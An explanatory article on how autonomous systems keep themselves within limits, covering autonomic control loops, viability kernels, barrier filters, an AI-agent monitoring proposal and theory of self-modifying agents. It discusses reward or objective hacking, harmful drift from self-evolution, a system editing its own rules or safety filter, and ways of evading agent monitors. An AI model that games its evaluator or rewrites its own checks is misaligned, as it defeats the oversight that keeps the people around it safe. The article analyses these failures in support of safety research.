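# How autonomous systems keep themselves viable: self-repair, adaptation and safe self-modification

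## What it means for a machine to keep itself viable

An autonomous system is a machine or program that works without a person directing each step. To keep working, it must hold conditions such as its power supply, temperature and free memory within limits, and its viability is its ability to do so. Some systems make small corrections, as a thermostat does. Others repair their own faults, and the most ambitious designs change their own code or goals. Biologists, engineers and management theorists have worked on the problem under different names, and in 2001 IBM made it a research programme when it proposed computers that would manage themselves.

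### A rover and its dock

A battery-powered rover that inspects pipework in a factory must drive back to a dock to recharge. Its charge and motor temperature are essential variables, meaning quantities that must stay within limits for the rover to keep working. The limits might be at least 10% charge and at most 80 °C. When the motor warms up, the controller cuts the speed until it cools. This is an example of homeostasis, the use of feedback to hold an essential variable near a set value or within a range. Thompson (2011), in *Viable Computing Systems*, traces the term to Walter Cannon, who used it in 1932 for a living body's ability to keep a stable state in changing surroundings.

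The viability kernel is the set of states from which at least one course of action keeps a system within its limits forever. A system can be within its limits now and still be outside the kernel. For example, a rover with 30% charge is safe if it is a short drive from home. At the far end of the site, the same charge may be too little to get back, even though every gauge reads normal.

Suppose one of the rover's wheels jams. If the rover keeps going and still sends half its readings, it has survivability, the ability to keep delivering essential services, perhaps reduced ones, during and after damage or attack. *Managing the Impact of Change Through Survivability and Pliability* (Mekdeci, 2013) lists three ways to achieve this: make a disturbance less likely to reach the system, lose less when it does, and recover sooner. The rover is self-healing if its software also detects the jam, traces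 it to a stalled motor driver and resets the driver without a technician.

A behaviour constraint is a rule about what a system must or must not do, whatever the effect on performance. For example, the rover must never drive on the factory's painted walkway, even though it is the shortest way to the dock.

So far the rover's program has stayed the same. Self-modification is any change a system makes to its own code, parameters, memory, tools, decision rules or goals, so it includes both setting a new cruising speed and rewriting the route planner. If a language model plans the rover's jobs, the code that manages the model's tools, memory and sequence of steps is called the agent harness. The rover could rewrite the harness without changing the model. Self-evolution is repeated self-modification with selection. For example, the rover might generate twenty variants of its planner every night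 at the dock, test them and keep the best.

What counts as best depends on the evaluator, which is the test, score or judge that decides whether a repair or modification stays. If the evaluator scores a planner by the charge left at the end of the day, a planner that never leaves the dock gets full marks. This is objective hacking, which means raising the measured score without solving the underlying problem. Misevolution, a harmful change that comes from the system's own self-evolution, can take longer to appear. For example, if selection favours slightly shorter routes over several weeks, the rover's routes could gradually move towards the walkway until it drives among the day shift, even though nobody attacked it or asked for this change.

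An admission gate, which is a check that a proposed modification must pass before it takes effect, might have caught it. Here the check could perhaps have been a simulated day with pedestrians. Rollback, the return to an earlier version or state, helps only after somebody has noticed the harm, and it cannot undo injuries to a person the rover has already hit.

### Regulation, repair and redesign

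The rover can respond to a problem by adjusting an action, restoring a part, or changing its own rules or structure. Adjusting an action is called regulation. If the charge falls faster than expected, the controller lowers the speed or switches off a lamp. It needs only a current reading, a limit, and a rough idea of which way each action moves the reading, not the reason the charge is falling. A bad adjustment usually does only temporary damage, since the next one can undo it, but if the gauge sticks at 60%, the rover will keep driving until the battery runs out. Kephart and Chess (2003), in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, also warned that components which each adapt to the others may never settle, even when outside conditions hold steady.

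Repair requires more, because the software has to find the faulty part and needs either a spare or a record of what the part was like when it worked. *A survey of Autonomic Computing* (Huebscher and McCann, 2008) adds that healing must not harm the system further, for instance by introducing new bugs or losing vital settings. This condition is easy to fail. Reinstalling the rover's navigation software would fix a corrupted map, but if the factory-default map has no walkway on it, the repair would also delete a behaviour constraint. Tests of whether the rover can find its dock would not reveal the loss.

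Redesigning a system requires knowing what the old rules were for, which designers often never wrote down. A redesign can break anything, including the tests that would have revealed the break. Mekdeci proposes to contain such changes with a property he calls pliability. The designers state in advance how far a system may change without violating the architecture they intended and validated, and only changes beyond that boundary need fresh validation. He was writing about large systems made of smaller ones, such as a maritime security fleet, where many parties must approve a change. The idea seems to apply also to a machine that edits itself, provided the machine cannot edit the boundary.

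Both adaptation and repair can involve self-modification. Slowing down changes only what the machine is doing, but storing a new default speed changes a parameter and so counts as self-modification. A repair that installs a patch also counts.

### The autonomic control loop

In March 2001, Paul Horn, IBM's head of research, presented the company's autonomic computing programme, named after the part of the nervous system that regulates heartbeat and body temperature without conscious attention. The motive was practical. In *The dawning of the autonomic computing era*, Ganek and Corbi (2003) attributed about 40% of computer outages to operator error, which they blamed on the complexity of the systems rather than on the operators.

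In IBM's design, software called the autonomic manager controls a managed element, which may be a database, a web server or a whole cluster of machines. The manager receives readings from the element through sensors and makes changes to it through effectors. It works in four steps (monitor, analyse, plan, execute) that all draw on a shared store of knowledge, hence the abbreviation MAPE-K.

Ganek and Corbi give the example of a company's application server that freezes now and then for several seconds, during which no customer's transaction goes through. In the monitor step, the manager collects live readings from the server. In the analyse step, it compares them with stored records of past problems and finds a match, which suggests that the caches, the memory set aside for frequently used data, are too small. The manager then plans larger settings, executes the change before the next freeze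 without interrupting the service, and sends the administrator a report of what it did. The diagnosis depends heavily on the stored records, and without a record of an earlier freeze, the manager might not have identified the problem from the same readings. Ganek and Corbi meant the case to illustrate what such software could do, so it doesn't show how often the diagnosis would be right.

Kephart and Chess describe a harder case, in which the system introduces the fault itself. An accounting system installs an upgrade of five modules. Minutes later, its regression tests, which rerun known cases to check that the results still hold, find faulty output in three of them, and the system immediately reverts to its old version. It can do this before finding the cause because rollback needs only a failed test and a saved copy. A diagnostic component then uses the log files and a map of the dependencies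 between modules to infer which of the three is at fault, and sends a ticket to a human developer, who debugs the module.

People also set the manager's aims by writing policies. Huebscher and McCann describe rules of the form "when this event occurs and this condition holds, do that", which are easy to read but can conflict in ways that show up only while the system is running. A goal policy specifies the desirable states, such as a response time under two seconds, and the manager works out how to reach one. If it can't reach any of them, the policy gives it no way to rank the undesirable states. A utility function solves this by giving every state a value, but someone has to put a number on everything that matters.

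Kephart and Chess expected self-management to greatly reduce human error, but also to magnify the consequences of any errors people still made in setting goals. If a dangerous goal got past the system's checks, they expected the system to rely on "deep-seated notions of what constitutes acceptable behavior". They did not say where the system would store those notions, or what would stop an upgrade from altering them.

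### Inside the design and beyond it

The control loop handles conditions that somebody foresaw. Weyns and Andersson (2023), in *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain*, mark its limit with a term from self-driving cars. A system's operational design domain (ODD) covers the conditions its designers built it for. Formally it is a set of working points (u, c), where u is the usefulness the system delivers and c is the context it operates in, such that the requirements R, the constraints B and the intended context C all hold:

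$$ODD_S = \{(u,c) \mid (u,c)\ \text{satisfies}\ (R,B,C)\}$$

Self-adaptation moves a system within this set. One example is a network of battery-powered sensors that send readings by radio to a gateway. At 5 packets a second and little interference, minimum radio power is enough and the network lasts 5 to 8 years. When demand rises to 20 packets a second, the managing software switches to medium power, which reduces the lifetime to 3 to 5 years. Heavier interference requires maximum power, which reduces it to 1 to 3 years. The software only chooses among these three settings, all of which the designers provided.

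Self-evolution enlarges the set. Suppose the owners now want up to 40 packets a second, which no power setting can deliver. The system would search a "computing warehouse", a catalogue of components that each come with a data sheet and a usage guide written for machines, and find a radio module rated for 50. It would try the module in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and then install it. The new domain is the old one joined to the extension:

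$$ODD_{after} = ODD_{before} \cup ODD_{extension}$$

*The Vision of Self-Evolving Computing Systems* (Weyns, Bäck and colleagues, 2022) had already sketched this machinery for a city's traffic system. When dirty lenses spoil the camera images, the software flags an anomaly. An "evolutionary engine" then finds a noise-removal module in the warehouse, runs variants of the whole system in a sandbox, scores them on image resolution and quality, and replaces the running architecture with the best one. This adapts the software to the dirty lenses, whereas repair would mean having someone clean them. Scoring variants this way could favor a bad one, because a program can produce a cleaner picture by smoothing away a distant pedestrian.

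Both papers are proposals, and Weyns and Andersson call their own architecture speculative in parts. They assume that the constraints B stay fixed while the system evolves, which keeps the formula simple, but self-modification puts that assumption in doubt. Another weakness is that when an anomaly triggers the evolution, rather than a request from the owners, the system can take its target from the new component's data sheet. The standard the component must meet then comes partly from its supplier. In the proposal by Weyns and colleagues, people can still set constraints on the system's behaviour and have ultimate control where the goals are critical.

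The British management theorist Stafford Beer came to the idea of viability by studying organisations. In *The Viable System Model*, Beer (1989) uses the dictionary definition of viable, "capable of independent existence", and treats both a brain and a steel company as sets of interlocking regulators of the kind the psychiatrist Ross Ashby called homeostats. Every viable system contains smaller viable systems and is itself part of a larger one. Beer also adopts Ashby's law of requisite variety, under which a regulator can counter a given variety of disturbances only if it has enough different responses. By that law, a system with a fixed set of responses will eventually fail in surroundings that keep producing new kinds of trouble, which is the basic argument for self-evolution.

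### Fitness, usefulness and obedience

Mekdeci defines viability differently from Beer, as the likelihood that a system will satisfy its stakeholders' needs over its expected lifetime. A rover that sits on its dock for ten years does fairly well by Beer's definition but fails Mekdeci's. The difference matters because a system's fitness (how well it keeps its essential variables in range), its usefulness to its operators and its obedience to behaviour constraints are separate properties. The parked rover is fit and obedient but not useful. The rover on the walkway is fit and useful, and probably inspects more pipe per charge than it used to, but it breaks the one rule that protects people.

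Improving one of these can harm another. In the sensor network, each increase in radio power improves delivery but shortens battery life by years, and the operators can see that trade-off because they measure both. Constraints often go unmeasured. If the evaluator's score leaves out the walkway, selection will favour a planner that ignores it over one that respects it, because respecting it makes routes longer.

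Adding a penalty for crossing the walkway helps, but a large enough saving can outweigh the penalty, so the rule no longer holds in every case. Keeping the rule separate from the score avoids this, but the rover might still be able to edit the rule, the map that marks the walkway, or the gate that checks both. Kephart and Chess foresaw that an attacker who altered a self-managing system's high-level policies would gain far more leverage than one who attacked an ordinary system. A system that can rewrite its own policies could do the same damage by accident. The safety question is whether limits on a system's behaviour still hold when the system can change itself.

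### What each kind of evidence can establish

A theorem can establish that a property holds in every case its assumptions cover, including cases that are never tested. If the rover's battery obeys a stated equation, a proof can guarantee that the rover reaches its dock, but measurement is needed to establish whether a cold battery obeys that equation. Simulation can run thousands of rover lifetimes, including ones that would destroy a real rover, and show that a mechanism is enough to produce some behaviour or that an unexpected failure is possible. A simulation can also estimate how often that failure would occur in a real factory, but the estimate's accuracy depends on how closely the simulated factory resembles the real one.

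A controlled experiment runs a real robot, program or AI agent through the same tasks with and without a change, such as an admission gate, so it can show that the change caused the difference in results. That finding is established only for the conditions tried. Weyns and Andersson likewise note that testing in general gives assurance only for the tested parts of a design domain. Ganek and Corbi quote David Clancy of NASA's Ames Research Center, who said that the test problem grows exponentially with the range of a system's behaviour. A self-modifying system can widen that range after testing.

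Kephart and Chess thought it virtually impossible to build test systems as large and complex as the real ones, and suggested testing new components in live operation beside trusted ones. Experience with systems in service, including cloud outages, shows what happens at full scale, with interactions that no one thought to test. It provides much weaker evidence about causes, because several things may go wrong together and nobody can rerun the same events without the automation.

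## The mathematics of staying within survival limits

Stafford Beer took the word "homeostat" from a machine that Ross Ashby finished in March 1948 at Barnwood House, the psychiatric hospital in Gloucester where he directed research. Ashby wanted to explain how a brain could be a machine and still learn to behave better. The homeostat's only function is to hold four variables within limits. When it fails, it changes its own internal connections at random until it succeeds again.

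### Ashby's homeostat

*Design for a Brain* (Ashby, 1952) describes a machine made of four identical units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. The variables the machine has to keep in range are the magnets' angles from centre. Each unit sends the other three a current proportional to its own magnet's angle, and coils in those units use the current to push their magnets. A switch sets the direction of each current, and a dial sets how much of it gets through.

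With some settings, the pushes cancel a disturbance through ordinary fast feedback. If an operator nudges one magnet, all four move and then return to centre. With other settings, the pushes reinforce each other, and the magnets swing outwards faster and faster.

A second, slower loop takes over at that point. When a magnet strays about 45° from centre, its unit's current becomes strong enough to close a relay, which moves a stepping switch to its next position. Each position gives the incoming current a different direction and strength, which Ashby took from a published table of random numbers. While the magnet stays out of range, the switch steps again every two or three seconds. Once it reaches a position where the fast feedback pulls the magnet back, the relay opens and the switch stops. Four switches with 25 positions each allow 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations, and the machine has no information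 about which of them will keep the magnets in range.

Ashby called this property ultrastability. A stable system comes back after a push. An ultrastable one also comes back after a change that turns its own feedback against it, because it replaces the feedback. He compared it to an aeroplane's automatic pilot that someone has connected to the ailerons the wrong way round. An ordinary pilot would increase every roll and never stop doing so. An ultrastable one would increase the roll only until it reached the critical angle, and would then try other settings until one of them levelled the plane. (This assumes that the plane survives the trials.)

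He tested the machine by disrupting it. In one test, a single unit fed back into itself, and he reversed the connection so that the current that had steadied the magnet now drove it away. The switch stepped once and the magnet came back. He reversed the connection again, and this time three positions failed before the fourth worked. In another test, he joined two magnets with a light glass fibre so that they could only move together, a complication he hadn't thought of when he built the machine. The system became unstable, stepped, and settled again. When he removed the fibre, it became unstable once more, because the new settings worked only with the fibre in place.

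Ultrastable systems appeal to designers because they need so little specifying. By Ashby's count, a designer stabilising an ordinary linear system of a thousand variables must set at least a thousand parameters correctly, whereas an ultrastable system of the same size needs about six decisions, such as where the critical limits lie.

The method works only if the limit that triggers a change lies inside the limit that destroys the system, and if something can sense when the first limit is crossed. Ashby gives the example of a seven-year-old girl who felt no pain, and whose mother more than once found her leaning against a hot stove. The method also fails against sudden dangers. If one particular position of the magnets released a spring that dragged them all out of range, nothing would stop the homeostat from drifting into that position, because every reading would be normal until the spring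 released. The switch must also wait long enough between steps for good settings to work, but not so long that bad ones do damage. Finally, the machine has no memory, so if it adapts to one environment, then to a second, and then returns to the first, it usually has to start again from nothing.

The homeostat has no equivalent of a behaviour constraint. The switch stops at any combination that keeps the magnets in range, even if that combination breaks a rule that the magnets' positions don't reflect.

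### Requisite variety and blind search

Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, gave a chapter to the law of requisite variety, the rule Beer adopted for organisations. Variety here is just the number of distinct possibilities. Suppose a system can meet $V_D$ different disturbances and its regulator has $V_R$ different responses. Suppose also that two different disturbances, met with the same response, always lead to different outcomes. Then each response can turn at most one disturbance into any given outcome, so at most $V_R$ disturbances can end in that outcome. The regulator therefore can't reduce the number of outcomes, $V_O$, below $V_D / V_R$. In logarithms:

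$$\log V_O \ge \log V_D - \log V_R$$

If the inspection rover can meet twelve kinds of disturbance and has three responses, at least four outcomes remain possible. It would need twelve responses to guarantee a single outcome. These figures rest on the strong assumption that different disturbances met with the same response always lead to different outcomes. In practice, one response often covers several disturbances. For example, slowing down cools an overheating motor whether the cause is a hot day, a steep ramp or a heavy load. A real regulator may therefore need far fewer responses than the formula suggests.

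Having enough responses doesn't help unless the system can find the right one in time. The homeostat has plenty of settings, but it tries them blindly, and Ashby worked out how long this search would take in a larger machine. If each setting has a one in ten chance of suiting any given environment, and the machine takes a second on average to find one that does, then finding a setting that suits three environments takes 100 seconds, and finding one that suits twenty takes about 3.2 billion centuries.

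The number of variables has the same effect. Suppose each of $N$ variables has a probability $p$ of settling in any given second. If all of them must settle in the same second, the average wait is

$$T = \frac{1}{p^N}$$

which for a thousand variables and $p = 1/2$ comes to about 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries. Ashby concluded that people, if they learned as the homeostat does, "would wait for ever".

Ashby proposed dividing the system up. If the variables can settle one after another, and each stays settled once it has, the wait falls to $N/p$, or 2,000 seconds. (The book gives 8 minutes, which doesn't follow from its formula.) If they can all settle independently, the whole system takes seconds. Crystals form one molecule at a time, and would never form if billions of molecules had to fall into place together. But dividing the system up requires parts that don't disturb each other. The rover's speed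 affects its motor temperature and both affect its charge, so a speed setting that fixes one problem can bring back another. Ashby accepted this, and spent much of the rest of the book on systems whose parts are connected only some of the time.

The calculation also assumes that a failed trial yields no information. The homeostat's relay registers only whether a magnet is out of range, so a setting that nearly works counts the same as one that is far off. A search guided by near misses can be far quicker.

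Another solution is to test actions in a model before taking them in the world. In a 1970 paper, Conant and Ashby set out to prove that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. The homeostat's final settings may count as a model in a weak sense, since they fitted the glass fibre, but the machine could not use them to predict the effects of its actions.

### The viability kernel

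Looking ahead is what the viability kernel formalises. The French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin defined it for any system whose future depends on its present state and on the choices open to it. Let $K$ be the set of permitted states, and let $\mathcal{S}(x_0)$ be the collection of all the courses that events can take from a starting state $x_0$. The kernel is

$$\mathrm{Viab}(K) = \{x_0 \in K \mid \exists\, x(\cdot) \in \mathcal{S}(x_0) \text{ such that } x(t) \in K \text{ for all } t \ge 0\}$$

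Here $\exists$ means "there exists". The definition doesn't rank the courses, and one that keeps the rover on its dock for ever qualifies.

*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026) gives a version of the kernel for systems with a finite number of states and actions that use resources, which is the form the rover needs. The calculation starts with a list of all the safe states. Each pass removes every state where no action the system has the resources to take leads to a state still on the list. The passes repeat until one removes nothing, and the remaining states are the kernel. The procedure always ends because every pass except the last removes at least one state.

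For the rover, let $d$ be its distance from the dock in steps and $c$ its charge in whole units. In each time step, the rover can move one step closer to the dock, move one step further away, or stand still. Each time step it spends away from the dock uses 1 unit of charge, and at the dock it recharges. The only limit is that $c$ must stay at 1 or more.

The first list contains every state with $c \ge 1$. On the first pass, the procedure strikes out all states away from the dock with a charge of 1, because any action would take them to 0. On the second pass it strikes out a charge of 2 at distances of 2 or more, since one step later the rover would be away from the dock with a charge of 1. The third pass removes a charge of 3 at distances of 3 or more, and so on. The states that survive are those with

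$$c \ge d + 1$$

The rover needs one unit for each step home and one left over when it arrives.

If the rover is at distance 4 with a charge of 3, it is still within its limits, but its charge will reach 0 in three steps whatever it does. Even if it drives straight home, it will stop one step short of the dock. It needed to turn back earlier, while it still had enough charge to get there.

The kernel also determines which actions are acceptable in each state, a mapping Aubin calls the regulation map. With exactly $d + 1$ units, the rover must head home. With $d + 2$, it can also stand still for a step, and with $d + 3$ or more, it can also move one step further out.

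The requirement is stricter when outcomes are random. In Tsiokos's version, an action is acceptable only if every outcome with a probability above zero leaves the system in the kernel. Suppose the rover's wheels sometimes slip, and a step then uses a unit of charge without moving the rover. If any number of slips in a row is possible, however unlikely, no state away from the dock is in the kernel, and the only guaranteed policy is to stay at the dock. If the designers can rule out more than $k$ slips per trip, the condition becomes $c \ge d + 1 + k$. The designers have to choose $k$, so even an exact guarantee can depend on their judgement about which accidents to ignore.

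Behaviour constraints fit this framework easily. To keep the rover off the painted walkway, the designers remove every walkway position from $K$. If the three-step route home from a position crosses the walkway and the permitted route takes five, the rover needs 6 units at that position instead of 4, so it has to turn back sooner.

### Paying for a repair

Suppose that wear in the motor doubles the energy needed for each step to 2 units. The rover now needs $2d + 1$ units to get home. At distance 3 with a charge of 5, it had one unit to spare before the wear. Now it needs 7, so it cannot get home unless it can repair itself.

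Suppose the repair takes one time step, uses 1 unit of charge in total, and restores the motor completely. The rover is then at distance 3 with a charge of 4, which is exactly enough to reach the dock. If the repair uses 2 units, the rover has a charge of 3 and stops short of the dock, even though the motor works.

Waiting is no better. If the worn rover drives one step towards home first, it reaches distance 2 with a charge of 3. The cheaper repair would then leave 2 units where it needs 3. More generally, with a repair that costs $r$ units, the smallest charge from which the worn rover can survive is

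$$c = d + 1 + \min(d, r)$$

| Distance from dock | Healthy rover | Worn, no repair possible | Worn, repair costs 1 | Worn, repair costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 7 |

Repair helps only when the rover is more than $r$ steps from the dock. Closer in, it can make the rover run out of charge. For example, a worn rover one step from the dock with 3 units of charge survives if it drives straight there, arriving with 1 unit. If its software always fixes a fault as soon as it finds one, a repair that uses 2 units leaves the rover with 1 unit and one step to go, and the battery runs out.

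Repairs use the same resource they protect. Charge here represents any resource that a repair uses up, such as the memory a server needs to rebuild a corrupted index when it is already short of memory. A self-healing system therefore needs to compare how much a repair will use with how much is left, and to detect faults while it still has enough to fix them.

### Control barrier functions

Listing states works for a toy rover. For machines that move continuously, control engineers often use a control barrier function instead. This is a function $h(x)$ that is positive when the system is safely inside its limits, zero at the edge of the safe set and negative outside it. An action $u$ is acceptable if it satisfies

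$$\dot h(x, u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x)$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes under that action and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. Far from the edge, $h$ is large and may fall quickly. Close to the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge itself it may not fall at all. A system that starts with $h(0) \ge 0$ and always obeys the inequality satisfies $h(t) \ge h(0)e^{-\alpha t}$, so $h$ never becomes negative and the system never leaves the safe set.

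In practice, the inequality works as a filter on the actions a planner proposes. If an action satisfies the inequality, the filter passes it on. Otherwise, the filter substitutes the nearest action that does. For many robots, finding that action is a small optimisation problem that a computer can solve hundreds of times a second. Some designs instead switch to a fallback controller, a simple trusted program, when the main controller proposes something unsafe.

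For the rover, $h = c - d - 1$ works, since it is the charge left over after the trip home. Time moves in steps here, so the condition limits how far $h$ may drop in one step, for example to no less than half its present value. Driving home leaves $h$ unchanged, because charge and distance fall together, so the filter always allows it. Standing still lowers $h$ by 1, so the filter allows it only when $h$ is at least 2. Moving outwards lowers $h$ by 2, so $h$ must be at least 4. The filter is more cautious than it needs to be to keep the rover in the kernel, and a looser limit on the drop would reduce this excess caution.

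Most of the effort in designing the filter goes into finding a suitable $h$. For the guarantee to hold, $h$ must leave at least one acceptable action in every state where it isn't negative, so its safe set must lie inside the viability kernel. The obvious candidate, $h = c - 1$, measures how far the charge is above its limit but fails this requirement because it doesn't account for distance. With that function, the rover could drive out until no action satisfied the filter's condition.

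Both methods need an accurate model. Suppose the motor is worn but the filter still assumes a healthy motor's energy use. At distance 3 with a charge of 5, it computes $h = 1$ and classifies the rover as safe. The rover heads home, has 3 units of charge after one step and 1 after two, and runs out on the third. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees safety only for a rover whose motor matches the model.

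These methods also need computation that grows steeply with the number of variables. If charge and distance each take 100 values, the kernel calculation covers 10,000 states. Adding motor temperature, wear, load and tyre pressure at the same resolution brings it to 10¹², and each further variable multiplies that by another 100, so the calculation can become too large to finish. A barrier filter takes little computation to run, but the computation needed to find a valid $h$ generally grows in a similar way unless the system has a convenient structure. Ashby's blind search slowed down for a related reason. His homeostat needs no model, but it makes its mistakes in the world rather than in a calculation.

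The filter is useful for a machine that modifies itself because the guarantee doesn't depend on how the planner works. The rover could rewrite its planner every night, and the filter would still block any action that led out of the safe set. Homeostatic reward, which scores a learning agent on how close its essential variables stay to their set values, gives no such guarantee because it only penalizes leaving the set. But the filter's guarantee covers only changes to the planner. If the rover changes its motor driver, the model may no longer match the machine, and if it can edit $h$ or the filter itself, the guarantee no longer holds.

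### A viability index for AI agents

*Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) proposes using ideas from Aubin's theory to govern AI agents, meaning language models that act through software tools. These agents have no battery, and nobody can write an equation for their behaviour as they can for a motor. The paper addresses agents that stay within their permissions but drift into harmful behaviour, for example because of a model update or an attacker who learns where the limits are.

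Their software, RiskGate, tracks three constraints. The safety constraint limits how far the agent's recent mix of tool calls and outcomes has moved from a reference pattern. The fairness constraint limits how much more often the system blocks one group of customers than the rest. The stability constraint covers the part of RiskGate that learns its own alarm thresholds. For each one the software computes a margin, broadly

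$$m = \frac{\text{limit} - \text{reading}}{\text{limit}}$$

which is 1 when the reading is zero, 0 at the limit and negative beyond it. After cutting off values below −1, it combines the margins into a viability index:

$$VI = 0.5\,m_{\text{safety}} + 0.3\,m_{\text{fairness}} + 0.2\,m_{\text{stability}}$$

A weighted average can hide a violation. Suppose the safety reading is 20% over its limit, for a margin of −0.2, while the other two margins are a perfect 1. The index is −0.1 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.4. This is above the 0.3 threshold, so the index does not trigger a response even though the agent has broken the constraint with the largest weight.

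Marín and Chaudhary recognise the problem, and RiskGate also classifies each constraint separately as interior, boundary or exterior. The whole system takes the worst class that any constraint receives. In this example the safety constraint is exterior, so the system is too, which is enough to make RiskGate's controller, the Autopilot, tighten its thresholds. The design needs this classification because the index alone would never trigger a response to a fairness violation if the other margins were perfect. However large the violation, the cut-off at −1 would still leave an index of 0.4.

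The forecast has the same weakness. The software fits a straight line to the last 50 values of the index and estimates when it will reach zero. In a worked example, an agent screens 500 loan applications while the gap in block rates between a minority group and everyone else slowly widens. At application 300, the software forecasts that the index will reach zero in about 1,200 applications, but the fairness constraint is due to break after only 181. By application 500, the fairness margin would be −0.04 and the index still 0.634. Marín and Chaudhary call the forecast conservative because it can't be earlier than the first violation, at least while the trend is roughly straight, but a warning system should err on the early side. They suggest fitting a separate line to each constraint, which would fix this case. In the example, the Autopilot acts at application 300 because of a separate target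 for the gap in block rates.

Some attacks don't change the index. In a second example, an attacker sends five transfers of $4,800 to the same account, each just below the $5,000 threshold at which a second person must approve. The index stays at about 0.91, but a separate rule that checks the whole sequence blocks the fifth transfer. Both examples apply the equations to assumed numbers, and Marín and Chaudhary report no measured detection rates or false alarms.

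The index also differs from a viability kernel. An agent with three positive margins is within its limits now, as is the rover with a charge of 3 at distance 4. Showing that the agent can stay there would require a model of how it responds when the thresholds tighten. Marín and Chaudhary prove that their controlled system has a non-empty kernel, but they count a stopped agent as viable, so the proof requires only that the Autopilot can always stop the agent. They call the theorem "deliberately weak". Stopping may be a reasonable last resort for an agent that approves loans, but it would not help a rover four steps from its dock.

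The rule in the proposal most relevant to self-modification is that the Autopilot may tighten its thresholds but never loosen them. Loosening a limit would increase the margin even if the agent's behavior stayed the same. For example, if the safety reading is 0.10 and the limit is 0.085, the margin is about −0.18, but raising the limit to 0.20 makes the margin 0.5. An attacker who could provoke the system into relaxing its limits would therefore make it look healthier. As a result of the rule, the Autopilot can't undo its own excessive caution, which requires a human operator or the slower component that learns thresholds from experience.

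That learning component weakens the rule, because it can relax the same thresholds. It receives 1.5 points for blocking a real anomaly and 0.5 for allowing a normal action, and loses 1 point for a missed anomaly and 2 for a needless block. Marín and Chaudhary describe the heavier penalty for needless blocks as part of a conservative design. But if $p$ is the probability that an action is anomalous, blocking it earns more on average only when

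$$1.5p - 2(1-p) > -p + 0.5(1-p)$$

which simplifies to $p > 1/2$. On these numbers, the component does best by allowing a payment that has a 40% chance of being fraudulent.

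## What theory says about systems that modify themselves

A barrier filter protects the rover only as long as the rover can't edit it. Theorists have studied machines with no protected part, which can rewrite their planners, their tests and their goals. Most of the results are proofs about idealised agents, so they apply to a real system only to the extent that it meets the proofs' assumptions.

### The Gödel machine

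In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) described a program that may rewrite any of its own code only after proving that the change is worth making. He named the program after Kurt Gödel, the logician who showed in 1931 how formal statements can refer to themselves.

The machine starts with two routines. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own initial code, whatever its designers know about the environment, and a utility function $u$. Typically $u$ is the total reward $r$ that the machine can expect between now and the end of its life at time $T$:

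$$u = E\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\right]$$

The search produces candidate rewrites paired with proofs. The machine runs a rewrite only if the proof ends in a statement of this form:

$$u(\text{run the rewrite now}) > u(\text{carry on with the present program})$$

The test compares the expected utility of installing a rewrite now with that of keeping the present program and continuing to search. Both values count everything the machine would go on to do, including any later rewrites. Suppose the rover finds a planner that saves 5% of its charge, but expects to find one within the hour that saves 30%, and installing the first would delay the second. The first planner may then fail the test even though it is better than the present one. Schmidhuber derived his optimality theorem from this property of the test. The theorem states that if the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine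 makes has a higher expected utility than waiting for an alternative.

The guarantee is relative to $u$ and the axioms. If neither refers to the painted walkway, the machine can correctly prove that a route across it raises utility. The machine may also replace its utility function if the new one is better according to the old one. In an environment where one simple action earns all the reward, it may even delete most of its software, including the proof searcher.

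Building such a machine is hard, partly because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Any consistent formal system that covers arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine has to pass over some improvements. The search is also slow. The initial searcher runs every possible proof-writing program and gives each a share of time that shrinks with the program's length. If the language has 50 instructions, a program of 10 instructions gets about one part in 10¹⁷. Schmidhuber calls the method optimal because this slowdown factor stays the same as the problems get harder, but a slowdown that large matters to a rover with only one night at its dock. Finally, somebody has to write correct axioms for a physical machine in a factory. Schmidhuber accepts that real hardware makes errors, and suggests proving statements about probabilities instead.

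*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen et al., 2026), a survey that Schmidhuber co-wrote, treats the Gödel machine as the theoretical upper limit for self-improvement and mentions a 2012 effort to implement one. Later systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine test their rewrites instead of proving that they are improvements.

### Löb's theorem and the trusted successor

Proof-based rewriting also runs into a problem in logic. Suppose the rover's planner acts only when a proof system $T$ proves the action safe, and it must decide whether to install a faster successor that follows the same rule. The planner can't check the successor's actions one by one, because the successor is supposed to find actions the planner would never find. It needs a general argument: the successor will act only if $T$ proves the action safe, and whatever $T$ proves is true, so the action will be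 safe.

The planner can't prove the middle step. Write $\Box\varphi$ for "$T$ proves $\varphi$". In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that, for any $T$ strong enough to cover arithmetic,

$$\text{if } T \vdash (\Box\varphi \to \varphi), \text{ then } T \vdash \varphi$$

where $\vdash$ means "proves". In other words, $T$ can prove "if I prove $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ is true" only for statements it can prove anyway. So before the old planner can approve the successor, it has to prove each of the successor's possible actions safe, which is the work it wanted to hand over. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this in 2013 as the Löbian obstacle.

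One approach is to give the successor a weaker proof system. Let $T_1$ be a base system $T_0$ plus an axiom that whatever $T_0$ proves is true, let $T_2$ add the same axiom about $T_1$, and so on. A planner that uses $T_{10}$ can trust a successor that uses $T_9$. But this works for only ten rewrites, and each generation can prove less than the one before. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff looked at several ways to avoid this loss of strength and found only partial solutions.

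Another response is to give up certainty. Ren and colleagues point to logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. A logical inductor comes to trust its own later probabilities approximately, which Löb's theorem doesn't rule out. However, its guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful bound on how long that takes. The survey also lists reflective oracles, idealised devices that answer questions about programs that can consult the oracle. The oracles avoid paradox by answering at random when any definite answer would contradict itself.

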